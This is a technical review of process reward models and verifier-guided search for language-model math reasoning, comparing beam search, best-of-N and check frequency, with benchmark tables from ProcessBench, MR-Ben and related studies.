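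$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

Averaging more scores reduces the second part of the error, inconsistency. The first part, the squared bias, remains for pairs that the model ranks wrongly nearly every time. When language models judged their own solutions, more scoring made them more consistent, but the bias levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that the bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error. If a PRM gives the same text the same score every time, its error is all bias, and running it again can't reduce it.

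Even after heavy scoring, the models' choices among 128 finished solutions were on average 14.3 points less accurate than a perfect judge's. The much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight attempts at computer tasks, levelled off about 9 points below a perfect judge. A gap also remained when Buvanesh and colleagues used the scores to prune partial solutions, so the problem isn't limited to one small PRM from 2025.

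### Would a better verifier change the result?

Cinquin and colleagues tested a single PRM. Zhang and colleagues designed it to judge whether the current step is correct, and they consider a model that predicts future success better suited to search. The comparison might therefore have turned out differently with an outcome value model guiding the search.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a larger PRM helps. They ran greedy search with eight candidates per step on seven benchmarks, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator. Accuracy was 63.5% with the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 66.6% with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger PRM brought guided search level with best-of-8, which scored 66.5% using a different verifier, a 72-billion-parameter model that rates whole solutions.

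*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning*, which covered mathematics and database queries, found that tree search clearly beat choosing among finished solutions only when the verifier was at least 90% accurate. That threshold comes from older models, and it can't be converted into a correlation or used to work out how large a search has to be. Cinquin and colleagues kept at most four paths in their beam and sampled only eight solutions for best-of-N, so their results don't establish how the methods compare with larger budgets.

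## Verifier accuracy from grade-school to olympiad problems

The result of a guided search depends on the generator and the search settings as well as the verifier, so researchers test the verifier alone on finished solutions in which people have marked the mistakes. These tests show how its accuracy changes as problems get harder, and whether it more often rejects correct steps or accepts wrong ones.

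### Finding the first wrong step

Much of the evidence comes from a single test set, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 400 for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it is debatable whether a valid calculation with a wrong number is correct.

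Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first errors, using the official solutions for reference. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. Even among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH, compared with 66.7% of those from GSM8K. The discarded solutions may have been especially hard to judge, so verifiers could do worse on hard problems than their scores on this test suggest.

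The score combines two accuracies. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the exact location of the first error, and $c$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts in full. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

A verifier that accepts every solution finds no errors ($a = 0$) and accepts all the correct solutions ($c = 100\%$). The ordinary average of the two is 50%, but the F1 is zero. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier finds 32.4% of the first errors in GSM8K solutions and accepts 91.7% of the correct solutions, which gives an F1 of 47.9.

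In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), guessing from position alone found the first error in about 19% of faulty GSM8K and MATH solutions and 23% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. Two general language models asked to find the error did better, but their lead over guessing shrank as the problems got harder. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, found the first error in 52% of faulty solutions on GSM8K, 38% on MATH and 33% on Omni-MATH.

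### How far scores fall with difficulty

The table compares the *Math-Shepherd* verifier with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025, and with a newer process reward model (PRM). In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained the newer model to write an analysis of each step before judging it.

| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
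|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

Math-Shepherd's score drops by 24 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, half of its GSM8K score. Both Qwen PRMs lose about 16 points, or a fifth of theirs. Later training therefore raised scores at every level and reduced the drop in points by about a third. Most of the remaining drop doesn't seem to be due to model size, since the 72-billion-parameter PRM loses as much as the 7-billion-parameter one.

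GPRM's score doesn't fall, partly because it does worse than the Qwen PRMs on GSM8K. But on Omni-MATH it beats the larger Qwen PRM by 4 points with a fifth of the parameters. The larger Qwen PRM still has the higher average, although the GPRM comparison leaves it out. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall in a separate comparison.

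GPRM has an advantage on this test that it would not have in an ordinary beam search, because it reads the steps after the one it is judging. Later steps may show that a strange-looking step was a useful detour, or expose an earlier mistake through a contradiction. In the GPRM team's own analysis, a model without access to later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, and access to them cut this to 15.7%. During a search, those steps don't exist yet, so the generator has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it, which takes much more compute than scoring the partial path.

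General reasoning models can do better than any of these PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 82.4 on Omni-MATH, a drop of 11 points. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses harder problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. On its version of the error-finding task, GPT-5 scored 69.7, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored only 37.3, about half its score on Omni-MATH. The improvement from Math-Shepherd to Qwen therefore does not extend to much harder problems.

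### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

A verifier can make the search drop a valid path by rejecting correct work, and it lets invalid paths take up places in the beam when it accepts wrong work. F1 combines these two errors, and the next table shows them separately. "Rejected" is the share of correct solutions in which the verifier reports an error, and "missed" is the share of faulty solutions in which it fails to locate the first error.

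| Verifier | Error | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Rejected | 8.3% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| | Missed | 67.6% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Rejected | 2.1% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| | Missed | 21.3% | 25.8% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| GPRM, 14B | Rejected | 6.6% | 12.0% | 22.6% | 21.7% |
| | Missed | 37.7% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 27.5% |

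GPRM rejects correct solutions three times as often on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, and its F1 stays steady only because it also finds more of the errors. All three verifiers reject more than a fifth of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. Later training has greatly reduced the number of missed errors but has done much less to reduce rejections of correct solutions to hard problems.

Longer solutions give a verifier more chances to reject a correct step, but this explains little of the increase. The correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 7.4 on Omni-MATH. If the larger Qwen PRM wrongly rejected each step at a constant rate, independently of the others, it would reject about 3% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH, compared with 2.1% on GSM8K. It actually rejects 21.2%, which implies a rate per step seven or eight times as high.

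*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in verifiers that judge whole solutions. The study used 15 general language models both to solve problems and to check each other's answers, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The models accepted fewer correct solutions as difficulty rose, both on 2,347 mathematics problems and on questions about general knowledge and logic. One likely reason is that a model checking a solution often solves the problem itself and compares the answers. On a hard problem its own answer is more likely to be wrong, which makes it more likely to reject a correct one.

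Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so some of these rejections may have been justified. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions that contain a faulty step rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A careful verifier would reject more "correct" solutions on hard problems for this reason alone. However, the rejection rates in the table above also rise, even though they count only solutions in which the annotators found no error.

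The ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty in the main experiment, although two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering rejected fewer wrong solutions on harder problems. On ProcessBench, both Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM miss more errors on harder problems, but that benchmark requires locating the first error, which is harder than rejecting a faulty solution. On *Hard2Verify*, the larger Qwen PRM rejected 78% of the faulty solutions but located the first error in only 28%. A verifier can get credit for rejecting a solution even when it flags the wrong step. In a beam search, flagging an error too early could remove a path while it is still valid.

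### Why both errors can remove valid paths

A verifier that accepts invalid paths can also make the search drop a valid one, because the beam has limited places. Suppose a step has 64 candidates, only one of them valid, and the search keeps 8. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the search picks at random from the accepted ones, using rejected ones only if places remain. If the verifier accepts valid paths 95% of the time and invalid ones 30% of the time, the valid path has only about a 0.40 chance of surviving, because it competes with 19 wrongly accepted paths on average. Cutting the acceptance rate for invalid paths to 10% raises that chance to about 0.90. If the rate for invalid paths stayed at 10% but the verifier accepted valid paths only 80% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.76.

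In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) consider accepting wrong steps a more serious error than rejecting correct ones. On PRMBench, another test of step checking, the smaller Qwen PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct although only 14.2% of the solutions are, because a faulty solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. A PRM can do well on such data by giving nearly every plausible step a high score.

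They also prove that wrongly accepted solutions permanently limit the accuracy of best-of-N, whereas wrongly rejected ones only increase the number of samples it needs. The proof assumes that new samples can be drawn from scratch. A beam search can't do this once it has dropped its last valid path, so its wrong rejections can be as final as its wrong acceptances.

Their remedy, called PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial path, one right and one wrong. Some of the "wrong" steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they come too early. On PRMBench, the PRM trained this way accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. Training on steps that come too early may explain part of the increase in rejections, since a PRM that learns to penalise them may also penalise a correct step that skips a line of working.

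On ProcessBench, as the PRM caught more errors, it also rejected more correct solutions, and this trade-off was worse on harder problems. By the third stage of this training, the share of errors it caught on GSM8K had risen by 2.4 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it accepted had fallen by 2.6 points. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors caught rose by 3.9 points, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell by 12.9 points, and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

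The same trade-off appears when researchers adjust a verifier without retraining it. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made language models stricter or more lenient by changing their internal activations as they checked a solution. Qwen3-8B originally accepted a solution that simplified $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$, but found the correct value, $x + 59$, when made stricter. It also rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because it was unclear which side was the length, and making it more lenient corrected this error. Applying the same adjustment to every solution reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Results were better when the choice between stricter and more lenient was made separately for each solution, based on how likely it was to be correct.

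Repeated checking can also make a verifier stricter. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a system for checking advanced proofs accepts a proof only if it passes eight independent checks, and with an F1 of 82.1 it substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. If each check independently accepted 60% of flawed proofs and 97% of correct ones, the system would accept less than 2% of flawed proofs but only 78% of correct ones. Rejecting some correct proofs is reasonable when a wrong proof is worse than no proof, but a search that applied the same rule at every step could soon discard all its valid paths.

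### What sampled completions teach a verifier

*Math-Shepherd* marks a step correct if any sampled completion reaches the right answer, so a wrong step often gets a positive label because the generator later fixes the error or reaches the answer by luck. If each completion from a wrong step has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, sampling eight gives that step a positive label 83% of the time. A PRM trained on many such labels learns to give flawed steps high scores.

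On hard problems, correct steps are also commonly labeled incorrect, because every completion from a correct step may fail. Zhang and colleagues tried counting a step as correct only if a larger share of its completions succeeded. This should remove some of the incorrect steps that were labeled correct because of a lucky completion, but the resulting PRMs did worse on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 as the threshold rose. A stricter rule presumably also labels more correct steps on hard problems as incorrect.

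To compare sources of labels, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. The table's ProcessBench columns give F1, and its last column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight finished solutions.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
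| Completions (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions and differ only in the labels. Labels from completions produced the better PRM on GSM8K, where a generator usually succeeds from a correct step and fails from a wrong one. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 16 points higher. Human labels produced the best results on the three harder ProcessBench sets, with less than a third as much data as the judge's, but they gave lower best-of-8 accuracy than either 860,000-solution dataset.

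The two PRMs trained on completions have low scores on hard problems for different reasons. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data is too tolerant of flawed steps. It accepts 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but finds only 4.0% of the errors. The one trained on the larger dataset also misses most errors, finding 12.1% of them, but it accepts only 54.4% of the correct solutions. That dataset drew on about 500,000 problems and may have contained more correct steps from which the generator failed to reach the right answer.

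Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM only on solutions on which the completions and a language-model judge agreed. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, a PRM trained on the filtered data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Much of the improvement since Math-Shepherd therefore came from cleaner labels.

A verifier with a low ProcessBench score may still guide a search well, because a path with a wrong step is still valid if the generator can repair it. Of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions in the test set, 259 (34%) end in the right answer, compared with 7 of 207 (3%) on GSM8K. ProcessBench counts accepting any of these as an error, but keeping them would not hurt a search that needs only the final answer. Most of the errors that Math-Shepherd misses on hard problems lead to wrong answers, so this affects only part of the results.

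### Unfamiliar problems and unfamiliar generators

A harder test set usually changes several things at once. The problems are less familiar to the verifier, the solutions are longer, and stronger models may have written them. On *Hard2Verify*, for example, a PRM from January 2025 judges later contest problems, so we can't tell which of these changes caused its low score.

Difficulty seems to affect the human-labelled PRM's score more than unfamiliarity does. Its labels came only from MATH, where it scored 62.6. It scored higher on GSM8K (68.2) and lower on the two olympiad sets (50.7 and 44.3). If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low scores, it should have scored lower on GSM8K than on MATH. However, the underlying model had probably seen many problems like those in GSM8K before it was trained on these labels.

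Zheng and colleagues point out that labels from completions should also carry over poorly between generators, because they depend on which generator writes the completions. If a solution jumps straight to a compact formula, a strong generator might finish correctly from there in six attempts out of eight and a weak one in none, so the same step would get opposite labels. A human judgement of whether the step is correct doesn't depend on which generator continues it.

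The results on ProcessBench agree with this argument. Both PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data date from 2023, before any of the test set's twelve generators existed. With the same base model, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels had an average F1 of 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd data had 28.9. PRM800K carried over to open models much better than the Math-Shepherd data did, even though it contains only solutions by a GPT-4 model, which had been one explanation for its weaker earlier results on their output. The two datasets differ in more than their labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the generator.

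Zhou and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they compared generators on the same problems. To measure error detection, they used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and sampled one wrong answer per generator for each problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B's errors are easy to spot because it often contradicts itself, while Qwen3-32B tends to build a coherent argument on a single early mistake. Some of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers may also be right, because questions with a faulty official answer would make up more of a strong model's apparent failures.

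This experiment separates the effect of the solutions from that of the problems, but it varies the generator's strength rather than the verifier's familiarity with it. The verifiers were general language models not trained on any particular generator's solutions. A cleaner experiment would train a PRM on one generator's solutions and test it on those of a different, equally strong generator, using both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

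For search, the finding means that upgrading the generator can make an old verifier less useful. A stronger generator writes more valid paths, but its invalid ones are more likely to get high scores. The paper on verifier strictness cites evidence that evaluators trained on older models' answers do poorly on newer models' answers. It also notes that some recent, much smaller general models check steps better than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

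### Judging steps and ranking candidates

ProcessBench turns each score into a yes or no, whereas beam search uses only the order of the scores. A PRM that gives every correct step 0.60 and every wrong step 0.55 would accept everything at a threshold of 0.5, so its F1 would be zero, but it would guide a search perfectly.

Suppose a PRM classifies 95% of steps correctly. It gives most correct steps 0.90 and most wrong ones 0.10, but one wrong step in twenty gets 0.95. At a step with 2 valid paths among 64 candidates, a search that keeps the two highest-scoring paths will lose both valid ones about 82% of the time, because at least two of the 62 invalid paths will usually score 0.95. The PRM's few errors do so much damage because they rank above the correct steps, and the search keeps only the top of the ranking.

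Tests of step correctness also don't measure how well a verifier chooses among several correct steps, of which only one may make progress towards the answer. A PRM that recognised every correct step would give all of them high scores.

Results from Zhang and colleagues show that ProcessBench scores can be a poor guide to how well a verifier ranks solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a verifier trained to score whole solutions, had an average F1 of 38.9 at finding errors, compared with 78.3 for the PRM of the same size. But when each chose among eight finished solutions, their average accuracies were nearly the same, at 68.9% and 69.3%. *SAPO* (2026) also found that best-of-N and step accuracy led to different assessments of the same verifiers.

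Best-of-N results aren't a reliable guide to step-by-step search either. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd's, gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest step score on the final step, which usually states the answer. Such a PRM can choose well among finished solutions by scoring their answers, but a beam search has to discard paths long before they reach an answer.

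Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM to rank steps directly. The two steps in each training pair share the same partial path, and the PRM only has to score the right one higher. The resulting PRM rejected more correct solutions on ProcessBench but improved guided beam search on both MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. This makes sense if the training lowered the scores of wrong steps more than those of correct ones, because beam search can keep a valid path with a low score as long as competing paths score even lower. The evidence is limited, since they used only 100 of the MATH500 problems and an AIME exam has 15 questions. They also chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing among the finished solutions rather than from keeping better partial paths.

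## When a wider beam helps and when it hurts

With a good enough verifier, guided search can greatly reduce the number of attempts a generator needs. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the generator to a monkey that types at random until it reproduces a text. On a keyboard with 26 letters, the monkey needs 26 tries on average to hit a particular letter. A three-letter word takes about 78 tries if a perfect judge checks every letter and keeps the correct ones, but 17,576 if the judge checks only whole words.

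By the same arithmetic, search does better whenever each correct step is fairly likely but a complete correct solution is rare. He and colleagues prove that their filtered beam search can make the final choice without a verifier. The number of tokens it must sample then grows roughly in proportion to the solution's length, as long as the correct path stays more probable than competing paths.

Real verifiers make errors, however, and a wider search gives those errors more chances to decide the outcome.

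### Why the highest score is too high

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) calculate how many candidates a noisy verifier can handle. They assume that a step has one valid candidate, whose true quality exceeds every other candidate's by Δ, and that each score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

A single score is then right on average, but the highest of many scores is not, because it usually belongs to a candidate that was lucky. If $n-1$ invalid candidates all have the true quality $\mu_w$, the best score among them is on average about

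$$\mu_w + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

The valid path gets no such bonus, since it has only one score. The bonus grows with the number of candidates until it equals Δ, which happens at

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Up to this limit, the valid path scores higher on average than the best invalid one. The limit is 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. Small improvements in the verifier raise the limit quickly, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the verifier before widening the beam.

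These limits are too low even under the model's own assumptions, because the square-root formula is accurate only for very large numbers of candidates. For 15 invalid candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, but the exact average is 1.74σ. With exact averages, the limit is 28 candidates when Δ/σ is 2 and more than 400 when Δ/σ is 3.

### Beyond the limit

Dalal and colleagues' model does not imply that a search with more than $\hat n$ candidates does worse than a generator that writes a single solution without selection, though they expect it to. The table shows how often the valid path gets the highest score when the number of candidates is near the limit $\hat n$.

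| Δ/σ | Candidates | Valid path scores highest | A random pick is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1.1% |

The verifier is still much better than chance at and beyond the limit. With Δ/σ = 2 and 64 candidates, far beyond the limit of 8.4, it ranks the valid path first 38% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick. A generator that produces a valid step only about once in 64 tries would gain a great deal from the search.

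In the model, the valid path wins less often as the number of candidates grows, but only because the number of valid paths stays fixed at one. A real generator that writes more candidates also writes more valid ones.

The limit also concerns only the top-scoring candidate, whereas a beam keeps several. When Δ/σ is 1, the formula allows only two or three candidates, but a search that keeps 4 of 16 retains the one valid path 61% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and therefore describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe width, so it can't show that wider searches do harm.

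If a wider beam does reduce accuracy, the cause is probably something the model leaves out, such as bias or uneven noise.

### A test in ten subjects

Dalal and colleagues tested two kinds of score on MR-Ben, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. MR-Ben was built to test whether models can find and fix mistakes in solutions (*Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey), but Dalal and colleagues had the models answer the questions themselves.

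One score came from the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model (PRM), and the other was the generator's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Perplexity would be a convenient guide if it worked, because it needs no extra training. With a beam width of k, the search kept k paths and generated k continuations of each, so a width of 4 meant 16 candidates per step. A width of 1 meant a single solution with no selection. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten subjects.

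| Generator | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With the PRM, all three generators improved by 3.4 to 8.9 points at width 4. With perplexity, Qwen's accuracy stayed flat and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. The generators and the search were the same, so the difference must come from the scores. Later PRMs are much better than *Math-Shepherd*'s at finding errors, so this is good evidence that even a fairly weak PRM can make guided search worthwhile.

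Width 2, which needs only 4 candidates per step, produced more than half of each gain. For Mistral, it produced 8.5 of the 8.9 points, so going from 4 candidates to 16 added only 0.4 points.

The standard errors are large, ranging from 1.0 to 3.7 points. If the errors at different widths were independent, Llama's loss with perplexity would be about 1.5 standard errors, and each gain with the PRM about 2. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from differences between subjects, which are the same at every width, so comparing widths within each subject would give a clearer answer.

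The comparison also leaves out repeated sampling. A search at width 4 generates about 16 times as much text as a single solution, and a majority vote over 16 solutions might have produced similar gains.

### Did the PRM help outside mathematics?

The PRM was trained only on mathematics problems, so a gain across ten subjects is surprising. The average weights each subject equally, so if two of the ten were mathematics and accuracy in the other eight didn't change, Mistral's accuracy in those two would have had to rise by about 45 points. That is hard to believe, so the PRM almost certainly helped in other subjects too.

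It could still have helped mainly in subjects that involve calculation, such as physics and chemistry. Dalal and colleagues plot accuracy for each subject but discuss only high-school biology in detail, where Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7% with perplexity as the scorer and a beam width of 4. *VersaPRM* (2025) tests PRMs trained on mathematics, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, on 150 questions from each of 14 fields, from engineering to law and history.

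### What the experiment says about the limit

The results agree with the formula but hardly test it, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either score. Search with perplexity didn't help, so they infer that its ratio is low, and search with the PRM helped up to 16 candidates, so they infer that its ratio is at least 2.33. If accuracy with the PRM had peaked at width 2, they could have explained that equally well by inferring a ratio of about 2.

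They also did not observe the predicted decline with a PRM. They tested widths only up to 4 because one run on one subject at that width took about a week on a single A100 GPU. The closest evidence for the decline comes from Yu and colleagues, whose searches on MATH either gained no coverage or lost some as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 128.

To explain the losses with perplexity, Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4. The wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score, but a search that selects for a score will nearly always end with a better score than an unselected solution, whether its answer is right or wrong. A more useful test would be whether the score improved just as much on questions where the search turned a wrong answer into a right one.

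In one example, the correct path lost to a wrong one that scored 0.009 higher. A beam of four would normally have kept both, and both already contained an answer, so this looks like a bad choice between finished solutions rather than a valid path lost to pruning.

In 44.3% of 2,770 biology selections, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. Dalal and colleagues suggest using such small margins as a warning sign, since measuring them requires no answer key. For a search that keeps four paths, the margin between fourth and fifth place seems more relevant, because the search discards every path below fourth. They also suggest running the search at widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems with known answers and widening it only if accuracy improves, which is simpler and probably more reliable than checking margins.

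### Easy problems, hard problems and larger budgets

An older experiment did include large budgets and a comparison with best-of-N. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested one of Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH500. They first tried a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but found it so easy to exploit that even best-of-N often picked wrong solutions with high scores. They attributed this to differences between PaLM 2's solutions and the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset. They then used the *Math-Shepherd* method to train a PRM on their own generator's completions, so the PRM's scores estimated that generator's chance of success.

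At a budget of N, best-of-N sampled N complete solutions. Beam search wrote N candidates at each step, kept a fraction of them and continued each survivor several times to get back to N. The two methods therefore generated roughly the same amount of text, unlike in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, where the search generated eight times as much. Both used a weighted vote, which adds up the PRM's scores for all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

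Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often ended up less accurate.

Snell and colleagues then divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-N. On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

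In the model by Dalal and colleagues, the most dangerous case is a single valid path among many invalid ones. Easy problems have plenty of valid paths, so the damage on them is the opposite of what one would expect from the model. Snell and colleagues found that some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. These failures seem to come from systematic flaws in the PRM, since independent noise would not keep favoring the same kinds of bad solution. A bigger search is more likely to find such flaws.

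The PRM presumably has the same flaws on harder problems, but best-of-N leaves more room for improvement there. If the generator seldom writes a correct solution, searching with even a flawed PRM can make correct solutions more common.

Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead, with the generator writing up to three further steps from each candidate and the PRM scoring the result. This generally did worse than the other methods for the same amount of generated text, although it should make the scores more accurate. Looking three steps ahead takes four times as much text per candidate, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates. The researchers also suspect that a stronger search exploits the PRM's flaws more effectively.

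Choosing the better method for each difficulty group nearly matched or slightly beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computing time, for example with 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 solutions per problem used to estimate difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far less computation.

In later work, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best method depended strongly on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on four datasets and found that no method was best throughout. For each type of model, the best available method kept improving as the compute budget grew, which suggests that a decline at large budgets is a reason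 to change the method, not necessarily to stop adding compute.

### Why coverage gives a different answer

Snell and colleagues found beam search most useful on fairly hard problems, but in the coverage results it fell furthest behind repeated sampling on the harder levels of MATH. Much of this conflict probably arises because the experiments measured different things.

Suppose a generator solves a hard problem 5% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. With 64 independent solutions, coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is 96%. But on average about three solutions are right, while about 13 give the popular wrong answer. The right answer wins a weighted vote only if its solutions score, on average, about four times as high as those giving the popular wrong answer.

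Now suppose that half of a guided search's final solutions are correct on 60% of such problems, and that the search loses every valid path on the other 40%. Its coverage is 60%, far below that of repeated sampling. But its accuracy is also close to 60%, because correct answers are common enough to win the vote whenever they survive. Repeated sampling could easily have lower accuracy.

On an easy problem that the generator solves 70% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is almost always right. Search can hardly improve on that, and it lowers accuracy whenever it discards the valid paths.

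The experiments also define difficulty differently. Snell and colleagues group problems by how often their own generator solves them, so their hardest group contains problems it almost never solves. A Level 5 problem in MATH was hard for high-school students, but DeepSeekMath 7B may solve it quite often. The PRMs differ as well, since Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on completions from the generator it would guide. Unequal computing time can't explain the conflict, because Yu and colleagues let the search generate more text than repeated sampling, and the search still did worse.

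The choice of measure is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the disagreement, but nobody has isolated its effect here. Researchers could do so with little extra work by reporting both coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer for the same searches.

Someone who has to submit one answer without a perfect checker should therefore give more weight to Snell and colleagues' results than to coverage. Cinquin and colleagues' comparison fits the pattern in those results fairly well, since tree search did best relative to best-of-8 on the very hard AIME problems.

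### How often to check

Beam search and best-of-N differ mainly in how often the verifier removes paths. Chen and colleagues developed VG-Search, a method that covers the range between them by varying g, the number of steps between checks.

1. The verifier scores all the candidates, and the search keeps the best.
2. The generator extends each kept path by g − 1 steps, with no competition.
3. The generator then writes several alternatives for the next step of each path.
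4. The verifier scores these, and the cycle repeats.

With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. A higher g means fewer cuts and fewer chances to discard the last valid path. In the earlier example, where each cut kept a valid path with probability 0.95, checking a 30-step solution every three steps instead of every step would raise the chance that a valid path survives from 21% to 60%.

The drawback is that the generator has to continue without help between cuts. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, a valid path stays valid through two unsupervised steps 96% of the time, but this falls to 64% if it gets each step right only 80% of the time. Strong generators should therefore need fewer checks than weak ones.

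Chen and colleagues found this pattern on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with a check every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy in roughly a quarter of the computing time that ordinary beam search needed to reach 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did best with a check at every step.

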